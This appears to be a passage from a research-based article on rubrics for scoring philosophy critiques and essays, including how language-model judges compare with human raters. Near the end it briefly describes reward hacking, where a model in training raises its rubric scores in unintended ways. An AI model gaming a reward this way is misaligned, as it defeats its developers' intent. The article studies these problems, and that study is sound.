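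| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing? | All of it is padding |
| Single issue | Does the critique keep to one objection? | It makes no other independent points |

A high score is good on every criterion except dead weight, where it is bad.

Centrality and strength are easy to confuse. Suppose someone argues that an AI's ability to remember everything makes it potentially dangerous, and a critic describes a harmless agent with a perfect memory. The example may be a strong refutation of the claim that such agents are always dangerous, but the original position doesn't include that claim, so the critique has low centrality.

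Strength and correctness can also differ. A critique that makes one decisive argument and nine bad ones scores high for strength but low for correctness. A critique that only corrects a trivial date may be correct without weakening the position. The only fixed link between the two scores is that a critique with no correct statements must get 0 for strength.

Several rules restrict what counts toward a critique's strength score. Objecting that "the position does not justify its claims" earns no credit unless the critic specifies which claims and why. Reporting that most philosophers reject a view also earns no credit, since only arguments about the issue itself count. A rater should also ignore points that are "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would obviously know them already. If a position has two equally plausible readings, a critique that refutes only one should score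 very low.

For example, the insult to car owners in the bus essay, scored as a critique of the cost objection, would get 0 for both centrality and strength because it doesn't address cost. It would get 1 for clarity and 0 for dead weight, since the rubric counts a bad argument as a failed contribution, not as padding. A rater who can't easily check who owns cars might give it 0.5 for correctness. If we reverse the dead weight score so that 1 is good and leave out the single-issue criterion, the insult's average is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 5, or 0.50.

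### Five ways to get one number

Let c stand for centrality, s for strength, t for correctness, l for clarity and d for dead weight. The calculation can omit the single-issue criterion because it describes a critique's scope and doesn't appear in the instructions for the overall score.

- **Weighted sum:** w₁c + w₂s + w₃t + w₄l + w₅(1 − d), where the weights add up to 1. This is additive aggregation, and a plain average is the version with equal weights.
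- **Product:** c × s × t × l × (1 − d), or the product of only some criteria, such as c × s.
- **Minimum:** the lowest of c, s, t, l and 1 − d.
- **Gate:** 0 if an essential criterion falls below a threshold, and otherwise the weighted sum. Conjunctive aggregation goes further and requires every criterion in a group to pass.
- **Overall judgment:** the rater scores the criteria, then decides on an overall score without a fixed formula.

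One position in LMCA claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers since David Hume have thought impossible. A critique accepts that the reasoning is valid but objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". One rater evidently thought this objection was mistaken, and gave the critique 1 for centrality, 0 for strength, 0 for correctness, 1 for clarity and 0 for dead weight. With the dead weight score reversed, so that 0 counts as 1, the average is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5, or 0.60, but the rater's overall score was 0.

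Changing the weights only partly helps. If strength counts for 60% and the other four criteria for 10% each, the critique still gets 0.30. A weighted sum would give it 0 only if centrality, clarity and dead weight each counted for 0%.

The next table applies the rules to this critique and two others. One attacks a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. It argues that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The other attacks the view that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom because only active interference by other people can do that. It argues that someone born without legs is as unfree to walk as someone whose government removed their legs at birth. The gate gives 0 if strength is below 0.25. The bottom row is an invented case.

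| Critique and rater | c, s, t, l, 1 − d | Average | Minimum | Product of all five | Gate | c × s | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is/ought | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Housing, Oesterheld | 1, 0.20, 0.85, 0.97, 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Housing, Kastner | 1, 0.70, 0.75, 1, 1 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Freedom, Cooper | 1, 0.30, 0.34, 1, 1 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
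| Freedom, Oesterheld | 1, 0.83, 0.95, 0.86, 1 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Perfect refutation, badly written | 1, 1, 0.40, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 | About 0.50 |

Averaging the criterion scores almost completely hides the disagreement about the housing critique. Caspar Oesterheld thought the critique nearly worthless and Alex Kastner thought it good, but their averages differ by only 0.09. They agreed that it was clear, free of padding and addressed the core of the proposal, and in the average those three easy points of agreement outweigh the one criterion that mattered.

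The minimum and the full product avoid this mistake, but the full product lowers the score too much for lesser faults. In the bottom row, the critique completely refutes the position it targets but has errors, padding and unclear passages. Under the rubric, a critique like this might be worth 0.5. The full product gives it 0.12, slightly less than Oesterheld's 0.16 for a critique that he thought barely weakened its target. The minimum gives it a more reasonable 0.40, but would give the same score if the errors were its only fault.

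A gate works well for disqualifying faults, but it makes scores jump at the threshold. If Oesterheld had given the housing critique 0.24 for strength, its score would be 0, but at 0.26 it would be 0.82. When the raters discussed differences of less than 0.3 in the middle of the strength scale, they occasionally found no concrete reason for them, so if a gate were placed there, whether a critique passed could depend on noise.

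### Why strength multiplies centrality

For the real critiques in the table, strength × centrality equals the minimum score because each rating has a centrality of 1 and no score lower than its strength. The product and the minimum are both close to the overall scores. The case for multiplying comes from the rubric's definitions. Centrality is the proportion of the position that would fall if the claims under attack were false. Strength is the proportion of those claims that the critique refutes, so the product is the proportion of the position that the critique refutes. A critique that scores 0.5 on both refutes a quarter of the position, so a reader who had fully believed the position should now believe it at 75%.

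We can check this with an example from the rubric, in which X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and Z follows from either, so Z has a 75% chance. If X were false, the chance of Z would fall from 75% to 50%, a loss of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. Now suppose the critique only halves the chance of X, from 50% to 25%, for a strength of 1/2. The chance of Z then falls to 1 − (0.75 × 0.5), or 62.5%, a loss of one sixth, which equals centrality times strength (1/3 × 1/2).

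By the same arithmetic, adding a failed objection doesn't change the product of centrality and strength. A critique that refutes X and doesn't address Y has a centrality of 1/3 and a strength of 1. If its author adds a hopeless attack on Y, the critique now attacks everything that supports Z, so its centrality rises to 1. But it refutes only a third of what it attacks, so its strength falls to 1/3 and the product stays at 1/3. The hopeless attack does lower the scores for correctness and single issue.

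The team's more practical reason for using the product is that raters often can't agree on how to divide credit between centrality and strength. One critique, for instance, about approval voting (which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like), makes a correct point but undermines it with a wrong and confusing example. Four raters gave it different centrality and strength scores, but their overall scores were all between 0.27 and 0.35.

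To explain such splits, the team imagines a critique saying that approval voting fails to meet some extremely important requirement, when the requirement isn't important. One rater may take the critique's target to be the claim that approval voting meets all the important requirements, which is central but which the critique fails to refute. Another may take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets this particular requirement. The critique refutes that claim, but little depends on it. The table gives possible scores for both readings and for a rater who hesitates between them.

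| Reading | Centrality | Strength | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important target, weak attack | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Minor target, successful attack | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Something in between | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Only the product is the same in all three rows, so the team doesn't try to settle disagreements about strength or centrality alone. It also uses only the product when it compares a model's ratings with a person's. It keeps both criteria on the form because they help raters think and understand one another's scores.

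If researchers checking a rubric calculated agreement on strength and centrality separately, both criteria might look unreliable, and the researchers might drop them even though they work well together.

### From the product to the overall score

Under the rubric, raters start the overall score from strength × centrality, then adjust it for the critique's insight, clarity and precision, and for any errors or unhelpful material. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while bad writing and errors might halve the score of a perfect refutation.

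The adjustments seem small in practice. For the housing and freedom critiques, four raters each gave a full set of scores, and none of the eight overall scores is more than 0.07 from the product. The raters were told to start from the product, so this isn't independent evidence that it is the right formula. It does show that they didn't often find the result too implausible to keep.

Insight is not one of the six criteria, so the adjustment lets raters reward it. This partly answers Sadler's complaint that fixed lists have no room for unexpected merits. But raters may also use the adjustment to reward a conclusion they like, and nobody can tell afterward how much was for each. A written reason for each large adjustment would reduce this risk.

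Scoring the criteria first also differs from implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the criteria but gives only an overall score. For example, the team's baseline prompt for language models includes the same questions about refutation, insight, clarity and errors, but the model gives only one number.

### How closely the raters agree

The team measures disagreement with a loss, which is 0 when two sets of ratings are identical. For most critiques, the formula is:

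loss = 0.5 × (gap in overall score) + 0.2 × (gap in strength × centrality) + 0.1 × (gap in correctness) + 0.1 × (gap in clarity) + 0.05 × (gap in dead weight) + 0.05 × (gap in single issue)

So half of the loss comes from the overall score and half from the criteria. If the human rater gave a critique less than 0.5 for clarity, the formula counts only the gaps in clarity and the overall score, since the other scores mean little when the rater couldn't understand the critique.

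For the freedom critique, Emery Cooper gave an overall score of 0.35 and Oesterheld gave 0.78. That difference adds 0.215 to the loss. The difference between their products (0.30 and 0.83) adds 0.106, and the differences in correctness and clarity add 0.061 and 0.014, for a total of about 0.40. This disagreement was unusually large. The next table shows the average loss of three raters and of GPT-5, the best model in the first round of tests, against Cooper's first ratings.

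| Rater | Critiques in common with Cooper | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alex Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

To find out how much discussion helps, the team had four people rate the same 52 critiques and two others rate part of the set. The raters first scored the critiques without seeing one another's scores. They then discussed them in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, or about nine minutes per critique, and continued in writing. The team told raters not to change a score merely because others disagreed. The table compares each person's ratings with the average of everyone's final ratings.

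| | Raters before discussion | Raters after discussion | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 52 critiques | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.169 |
| The 23 critiques that all six people rated | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.153 |

These figures slightly overstate how closely the human raters matched the average, because each rater's scores were included in it. Even so, on the smaller set, one person's first ratings were hardly closer to the group's final view than GPT-5's were.

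Some of the improvement came without discussion. Before seeing the other raters' scores, Cooper rechecked nearly all of her ratings, and her loss fell from 0.123 to 0.077, most of the way to the level that raters reached after the meetings. She could consult ratings by the best language models while rechecking, but thought they helped little compared with checking again. If a program can afford only one expert, having her score everything twice seems worthwhile, although this evidence comes from a single rater.

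Her first ratings also limit how well any judge can score against them. The team estimates that even a judge that reproduced the group's final average exactly would have a loss of about 0.126. GPT-5's loss on the same comparison was 0.206, so much of it may come from her errors rather than the model's.

### What the raters disagreed about

Large disagreements most often arose because raters read the position or the critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation. Sometimes a position's main conclusion was unclear. For example, the raters debated which claim in an essay by Oesterheld himself was the conclusion, and the answer affected the centrality of a critique that attacked one of the essay's starting assumptions. Large gaps in correctness were usually easy to resolve, since they often came from a rater wrongly estimating by eye how much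 of the critique was true.

Vague critiques were a problem when they hinted at an obvious good objection without stating it, because a rater who already knows the objection may read it into the text. Critiques by language models were especially difficult because a model sometimes made a correct point and then showed that it hadn't understood it. In the approval-voting critique, for example, the raters disagreed about how much credit the correct beginning deserved.

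Raters also had to decide how much outside knowledge to use. One position was that selecting an embryo that will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of it was that an act can be wrong only if it harms someone who would otherwise have been better off, and the selected child would not otherwise have existed. Philosophers have raised serious objections to that principle, though many people find it compelling at first. A rater who considers only the critique's initial appeal will score it higher than one who also considers the objections.

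Discussion reduced most of the large disagreements to gaps of at most 0.3 between any two raters, but three remained. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. On the freedom critique, they couldn't agree on how convincing the comparison between the two people without legs was. On the housing critique, they disagreed about whether anyone proposing forced relocation would already have considered the right to choose a home.

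A more detailed rubric might settle the question about housing, for example by stating what a position's author can be presumed to know, but it probably couldn't settle the question about freedom. If two careful people react differently to an imagined case, the average of their scores describes neither reaction, and reporting the disagreement would be more informative.

### How language models compare

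The team's second measure assesses only how well a model orders critiques of the same position. Mistakes about nearly equal critiques add little error. If a rater gave two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, a model that reverses them gets an error of 0.02, and one that ties them gets 0.01. In the first round of tests, GPT-5 had an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing.

A model can do well at ordering critiques and badly at matching human scores, or the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered critiques better than GPT-5 nano, with an error of 0.118 against 0.152, but its scores were further from the human ones, with a loss of 0.375 against 0.312. The average critique in the dataset gets an overall score of just over 0.3, so a model that scores every critique too generously will have a high loss even if its ordering is good. Only a few of the strongest models had a lower mean squared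 error on overall scores than giving every critique the average score would.

No formula for combining scores helps if the model's strength score is wrong. In the paper's example, a language model rated the is/ought critique that a human rater had scored 0. The model gave it 0.9 for both strength × centrality and the overall score, and its output praised the critique for pointing out the hidden "ought". Measured against that rater's scores, the loss is at least 0.63.

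The dataset has since grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, and the team now reports a simpler figure, the LMCA score. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, this score is the correlation between a model's overall scores and the average of the human raters' overall scores, multiplied by 100. The criterion scores are no longer used directly in the calculation. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible judge would score about 85 instead of 100 because human ratings are noisy.

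LMCA makes up 60% of their Conceptual Reasoning Index, and the rest comes from tests of logical consistency and decision theory. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the team loosely expected models to start reaching the ceiling on LMCA in about a year.

Models varied widely in other 2026 tests. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an ordering error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.100 for Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller open-weight model. Opus 4.8 seems clearly better than GPT-5, which scored 0.080, though the two figures may come from different samples of critiques. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used the team's weighted loss on 747 critiques and got 0.318 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.355 for Gemma-4-12B, much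 worse than GPT-5 did on the first version of the dataset.

The Qwen model made most of its mistakes on bad critiques. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* looks at 100 critiques that the expert had scored 0.1 or lower. The model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of those written by language models and 10% of those written by people. It may have given high scores for fluent, confident prose rather than good reasoning. But the team had used language models to filter the model-written critiques before adding them to the dataset, so the bad ones that remained were partly selected for their ability to fool such judges.

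Training the model on the experts' overall scores reduced the problem, and the trained model gave none of the bad model-written critiques a score of 0.9 or more. On one of the five data splits, longer training lowered its error on unseen critiques from 0.111 to 0.053. Most of the gain from the shorter training remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had learned more than the wording of its examples. The training used only overall scores, which suggests that a model can learn a lot about judging from good holistic scores, at least when the experts have worked through the criteria before giving them.

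### Applying the rules to whole essays

LMCA reflects the judgment of very few people. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the larger version, and the four main raters work at the same organization, Redwood Research. They may share assumptions about what makes a good argument that other philosophers would reject. Adding raters is time-consuming, since rating one critique takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour, according to the team's release note, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*.

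The critiques are also mostly short, and many make only one objection. An essay usually gives several reasons and answers several objections, so its rater also needs a rule for combining the scores of separate arguments. Suppose an essay makes two objections to a position and each refutes 30% of it. Averaging the scores gives 30%, so the second objection earns no credit, while adding them gives 60%. If the objections are independent, the second refutes 30% of the remaining 70%, so together they refute 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51%.

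That calculation follows from the rubric's definitions, but it holds only if the objections are independent. If the second mostly repeats the first, the essay has refuted little more than 30% of the position. If the two contradict each other, the essay may be weaker than either objection alone. A rater has to read the arguments together to tell which case applies. For a whole essay, it therefore seems best to score each argument's strength and centrality separately, then have the rater judge how much the arguments add to one another before giving an overall score.

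## Language models as holistic and analytic graders

A language model can grade thousands of essays without tiring, so the extra time analytic scoring takes matters much less than it does with human raters. It is still doubtful whether a model's scores on separate criteria are accurate, and whether they add any information to its overall score.

### Setting up a language-model judge

A developer can ask the model for one overall score, ask for a score on every criterion in one prompt, or send the essay with a separate prompt for each criterion. With four criteria, the first two methods would need one call each for the bus essay, and the third would need four. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, also includes yes/no checklists, under the name "atomic" rubrics.

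The developer also decides whether the prompt gives only the name of a criterion and its scale, describes every level in full, or includes scored examples, which serve the same purpose as anchor papers.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that even reordering or relabeling the score levels shifts the judge's scores. It recommends listing the levels from highest to lowest, labeling them with letters or Roman numerals, and showing the judge a full-mark answer if there is one.

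Some researchers also use the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible score. If the model gives a 60% chance to a 4 and 40% to a 3, they record the weighted average, 3.6. This separates essays that would otherwise get the same score.

### Agreement with human scores

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight models on three public collections of essays that people had already scored:

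- ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, each with one overall score from 1 to 6.
- ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by English learners, with scores from 1 to 5 on six criteria (cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions).
- DREsS has 8,487 essays by English learners, with scores from 1 to 5 on three criteria (content, organization and language).

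The models scored the essays with two prompts, one that gave only the names of the criteria and one that gave full descriptions of the score levels, both without examples. Llama 3.1 70B did best on all three collections, ahead of the much larger 405B version. Its quadratic weighted kappa with the human scores reached .60 for overall scores, but averaged only .32 across the set of six criteria and .41 across the set of three.

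Full descriptions helped all five models with holistic scoring. In analytic scoring, the descriptions lowered agreement in seven of ten cases (five models on two collections) and raised it in two. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several criteria give the model too many constraints to apply at once.

The models also scored harshly, especially on surface errors. With names only, the best model scored grammar 1.04 points and conventions 1.05 points below the human raters, but cohesion only 0.12 below.

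The holistic and analytic scores come from different essays, by different writers, with different human raters and scales, so comparing them doesn't show that models are good at holistic scoring and bad at analytic scoring. The analytic figure of .32 is also an average of six separate kappas, from .20 for grammar to .57 for cohesion, and the kappa of a total score is usually higher than such an average.

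### How much of the gap is harshness

Consistent harshness lowers kappa, and we can use the published means and standard deviations to estimate how much of the gap it explains. The average squared difference expected by chance is the sum of the variances of the two sets of scores and the squared difference between their means. For grammar, this is 0.69² + 0.54² + 1.04², or about 1.85. A kappa of .20 then implies an observed average squared difference of about 1.47. Adding 1.04 points to each of the harsher grader's grammar scores would lower both figures by 1.08 and raise kappa to 1 − 0.39/0.77, or .49.

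The table applies the same correction to all of the best model's scores. The estimates are approximate because the published figures are averages over two parts of each collection.

| Collection | Prompt | Reported kappa | Estimated kappa without the average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, overall score | Names only | .533 | .59 |
| | Full descriptions | .601 | .60 |
| ELLIPSE, six criteria | Names only | .321 | .50 |
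| | Full descriptions | .235 | .47 |
| DREsS, three criteria | Names only | .414 | .46 |
| | Full descriptions | .394 | .45 |

More than half of the gap between .60 and .32 disappears. Most of the effect of the prompt also disappears, which suggests that full descriptions mainly changed how harshly the model graded and hardly changed how well it told good essays from bad ones. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly found that, in tests on dialogue, more detailed instructions made judges less sensitive to prompt wording but barely improved their ability to distinguish between texts.

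The models' scores were also too close together. The standard deviation of the best model's grammar scores was 0.54, compared with 0.69 for the human scores. Adding a point to every score could correct a constant bias, but it would leave the gap between the best and worst essays too small.

These models are old by now, but newer ones have the same fault. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the fast, cheaper models of three leading developers, on 258 ELLIPSE essays. With one criterion per call, their scores averaged 1.28, 0.77 and 1.16 levels below the human ones. Rounding accounts for about 0.23 levels of each gap, because nearly half of the human averages fell halfway between two levels and the researchers rounded them up. Even so, 36% of the human labels were at level 4 or 5, compared with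 no more than about 4% of any model's scores.

Combining several models' scores doesn't solve the problem, because the models make similar mistakes. The median score of the three was less accurate on these essays than the best single judge. But the harshness isn't inevitable. Perplexity's Decider, a model trained to choose among fixed answers without writing any text, chose the same level as the human raters 51.0% of the time, about as often as one human rater matched the others (51.4%). Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain why it did so much better.

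Both papers suggest that the prompts may have left out things the human raters knew. A teacher who knows that a writer is learning English may forgive a missing article, while a model without that information may compare the essay with a native speaker's. Describing the writers in the prompt, or including a few scored examples, is therefore worth trying before changing the model.

### The same essays scored both ways

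Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, avoided comparing scores from different essays by using three sets of essays that had human overall scores from one project and human criterion scores from another. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produce both kinds of score. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how often two raters put a pair of essays in the same order with how often they put them in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1, and one rater being consistently harsher doesn't affect it.

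The criterion figures below are averages over the four or five criteria for each set.

| Essays | Judge | Overall score | All criteria in one prompt | One prompt per criterion | One prompt per criterion, with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative | GPT-4o | .44 | .44 | .45 | .54 |
| | Llama | .58 | .52 | .54 | .52 |
| About a text (first set) | GPT-4o | .70 | .66 | .66 | .67 |
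| | Llama | .70 | .64 | .67 | .67 |
| About a text (second set) | GPT-4o | .63 | .58 | .58 | .62 |
| | Llama | .67 | .57 | .61 | .62 |

Overall scores agreed better with the human ones in five of the six rows, though sometimes by very little. The exception is GPT-4o on the argumentative essays, where analytic scoring did clearly better when given examples and context. The overall prompts already included 10 to 18 scored examples, so the last column is the fairest comparison. Some of the advantage for overall scores may arise because human scores for a single criterion tend to be noisier than human overall scores.

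A test with somewhat newer models shows that the format also changes how harshly a model grades. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, score 125 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, both holistically and on five criteria. Switching formats changed the average score by between −0.79 and +0.41 of a standard deviation, depending on the model. A correction worked out for a model's criterion totals may therefore be wrong for its holistic scores. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear which format makes those models agree better with human graders.

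### Why a high correlation can mislead

A judge can agree well with human scores on each criterion even if it ignores the criteria. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) show this in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* with 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English. Eighty people had scored every essay overall and on ten criteria. The researchers combined the scores of the 12 most consistent raters, correcting for each rater's harshness.

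They then asked models to score each criterion in a separate prompt, and to give an overall score on its own. The table shows how closely the models' scores correlated with the human scores for three of the criteria. The row for one human rater uses a randomly chosen rater for each essay.

| Judge | What the judge scored | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
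| GPT-4.1 | The criterion | .848 | .810 | .340 |
| | Overall quality | .927 | .921 | .910 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | The criterion | .814 | .824 | .554 |
| | Overall quality | .758 | .771 | .724 |
| One human rater | The criterion | .737 | .723 | .696 |
| | Overall quality | .763 | .762 | .750 |

GPT-4.1's overall score predicted people's judgments of an essay's logic better than its logic score did. Llama, however, predicted judgments of complexity and logic better when asked about those qualities directly.

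This is because the human criterion scores were almost copies of the human overall scores, with correlations of .98 to .99 for these three criteria. A judge that repeated its overall score for every criterion would therefore look like an excellent analytic rater. Some of this overlap may be true halo, and some may be illusory halo, since the human raters gave the overall score first. Either way, a correlation of .81 for logicality doesn't show that the model recognized anything specific to logic.

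### Testing for relative strengths and weaknesses

Bannò and colleagues propose comparing each writer's scores with one another instead of ranking the writers. For each criterion, they subtract the average score across all essays and divide by the standard deviation, which puts the criteria on a common scale. They then calculate how far each criterion falls below that essay's own average:

deviation = average of the essay's standardized scores − standardized score for the criterion

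Suppose the bus essay's standardized scores are 0.2 for reasons, −1.0 for the reply to objections, 0.8 for organization and 1.2 for language. The average is 0.3, so the deviation for the reply is 0.3 − (−1.0) = 1.3. A criterion counts as a relative weakness if its deviation is at least as large as the standard deviation of that criterion's deviations across all essays, and as a relative strength if its deviation is at least that far below zero.

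Raising all four standardized scores by the same amount leaves the deviations unchanged, so a judge can no longer do well just by recognizing an essay's general quality. A judge that gave an essay the same standardized score on every line would have deviations of 0 and identify none of the essay's strengths or weaknesses.

The researchers scored each judge on how well it found the strengths and weaknesses in the human scores, with more weight on avoiding false alarms than on finding every case. A perfect judge would get 100 and random guessing about 12.

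| | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative weaknesses | 33.7 | 30.9 | 28.3 | 31.4 |
| Relative strengths | 32.0 | 35.6 | 31.8 | 34.6 |

The models could tell the criteria apart to some extent, about as well as one human rater, although two raters together did better on average. Bannò and colleagues conclude that models are better at finding weaknesses and people at finding strengths. The averages only weakly support this, because Llama shows the opposite pattern. The clearest support comes from GPT-4.1 on logicality, where it scored 45 for weaknesses and 21 for strengths, compared with 24 and 33 for a human rater.

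All these figures are somewhat inflated because they use whichever cutoff worked best on the same essays. A weakness is also defined relatively, so a "weakness" in this dataset could be a difference too small for a teacher to care about. If two standardized scores correlate at .98, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only √(2 × .02), or 0.2. The test would be more informative on essays with uneven scores.

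### Halo in model judges

Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt seems to reduce halo. Sunkavalli had six inexpensive models score 125 of the Brazilian essays on five criteria, first with all the criteria in one call and then with one call for each. He measured the correlation left between the criteria after a statistical model accounted for the essay's general quality, the judge's harshness and each criterion's difficulty. The median correlation fell from .31 to .16 with separate calls, and five of the six models improved.

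It is less clear whether models show more halo than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested they might, but it compared models scoring Brazilian essays with people scoring American ones. When he had the models score the same American essays as the people, the models' median halo was .19 on one set and .37 on the other, compared with .36 to .59 for the human raters. He treats the question as unresolved because the human figures varied greatly with how he calculated them.

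A weaker halo effect doesn't always mean more accurate scores. Huynh and colleagues found that scores from separate prompts usually agreed better with human scores, but often only slightly. Rao and Callison-Burch found the opposite on ELLIPSE, where showing the whole rubric at once made Luna and Gemini match the level assigned by human raters about 6 percentage points more often. One likely reason is that both models became less harsh. DeepSeek did not improve, and the study's eight other sets of texts showed little consistent difference.

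Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt also doesn't stop a model from forming a general impression, since it still reads the whole essay each time. On the argumentative essays, the rank correlation (tau) between GPT-4o's overall and criterion scores was .76 when the criteria had separate prompts and .75 when they shared one. For human raters, it was .59, although different raters gave the overall and criterion scores, which would lower the correlation.

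Yes/no checklists may need separate calls more than graded scales do. Huynh and colleagues also had judges check whether responses followed a list of instructions. GPT-4o's agreement with people had a tau of .46 when it answered one question at a time. Answering all the questions together made it answer yes too often, which lowered tau to .17.

In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, scoring one criterion per call took 4.9 times as many calls but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini, because most of the cost came from the text the models wrote, including their reasoning. A sensible default is to score the most important criteria in separate calls, then check on human-scored essays whether this helped.

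### How to validate a judge

The check needs a sample of essays from the same kind of writers and assignment that the judge will score. Two people should give the overall scores and two others the criterion scores, so that no one's general impression affects both. The sample should include some deliberately uneven essays, such as elegant ones with bad arguments. About 100 essays is a reasonable start, with half used to work out corrections and half to test them.

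The first thing to measure is the judge's average bias on each criterion. The margin of error is roughly twice the standard deviation of the differences between the judge's scores and the human scores, divided by the square root of the number of essays. If the standard deviation is 0.8 points, 16 essays give a margin of 0.4 and 64 give a margin of 0.2. Kucia and colleagues report that five essays were often enough to detect bias on ELLIPSE, but that was because the bias was so large. Their method also kept adding essays until the result became significant, which understates the number needed.

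Subtracting the bias removes only part of the error. On the Brazilian essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, correcting the models' average bias with 10 human-scored essays reduced their typical error from 191 points to 167, and using 100 reduced it to 160. The remaining error was disagreement about particular essays. Averaging repeated calls to the same model doesn't remove this error, because the model mostly repeats its mistakes. Checking the bias separately for weak and strong essays is also useful, since a model whose scores bunch together may score weak essays too high and strong ones too low.

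The correction applies to only one version of the model. When Sunkavalli moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, scores for the same essays fell by 133 points. Rescoring the same 20 essays after each update would have reliably detected four of the five version changes in his study.

The next test is whether each criterion score adds anything to the overall score. The organizer predicts the human score for a criterion, such as the reply to objections, from the judge's overall score alone, then adds the judge's score for that criterion and sees how much the prediction improves. Suppose the human score correlates at .60 with the judge's overall score and at .62 with its criterion score. The benefit depends on how closely the judge's two scores correlate with each other:

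| Correlation between the judge's two scores | Variation explained by the overall score | Variation explained by both |
|---|---|---|
| .90 | 36% | 39% |
| .60 | 36% | 47% |

The criterion score agrees equally well with people's scores in both rows, but in the top row it mostly repeats the overall score. If the improvement doesn't also appear in the other half of the sample, the judge's score for that criterion shouldn't be reported as a separate finding.

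This test would have detected a halo effect shared by the model and the human raters. A common alternative, which replaces one human rater with a model and checks whether agreement within the group falls, could miss it. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) used that alternative on students' answers in a test of critical online reasoning, and agreement did not fall on 91 of 103 criteria. That is encouraging, but it does not rule out a shared halo effect.

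Finally, the organizer can reverse the test and check whether the criterion scores improve predictions of the human overall score. Li and Ng's (2026) *ICLE++* is useful for this because it has 1,006 persuasive essays with human scores from 1 to 4 for overall quality and ten criteria. Persuasiveness correlated most strongly with overall quality (.72) and had the largest weight in a formula that Li and Ng fitted to predict it.

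One of their examples shows why a judge should still give its own overall score. An essay on abolishing prisons got 4 for vocabulary and for the clarity of its thesis, but 2 for persuasiveness and 2.5 for development. Its ten scores average 3.35, and the fitted formula gives about 3.0, but the raters gave it 2.5 overall because its argument was weak. If a judge's overall score predicts the raters' overall score in cases like this better than any formula based on its criterion scores, the organizer should use the overall score for the grade and keep the criterion scores for feedback.

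## Turning criterion scores into a training reward

A judge's scores can also serve as a reward for training another model to write. Flaws in the scores matter more in training than in grading, because the model changes in whatever way raises its scores, including ways the rubric's designer never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. The choice between adding up criterion scores and giving one overall score therefore affects what the model learns to write, as well as how accurately the judge scores essays.

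### How a rubric trains a model

Rubric-based reinforcement learning repeats four steps, usually for several hundred rounds:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A judge, usually another language model, checks each answer against the rubric.
3. A formula, or the judge itself, turns the verdicts on each answer into one number, the reward.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like those with above-average rewards become more likely, and answers like those with below-average rewards become less likely.

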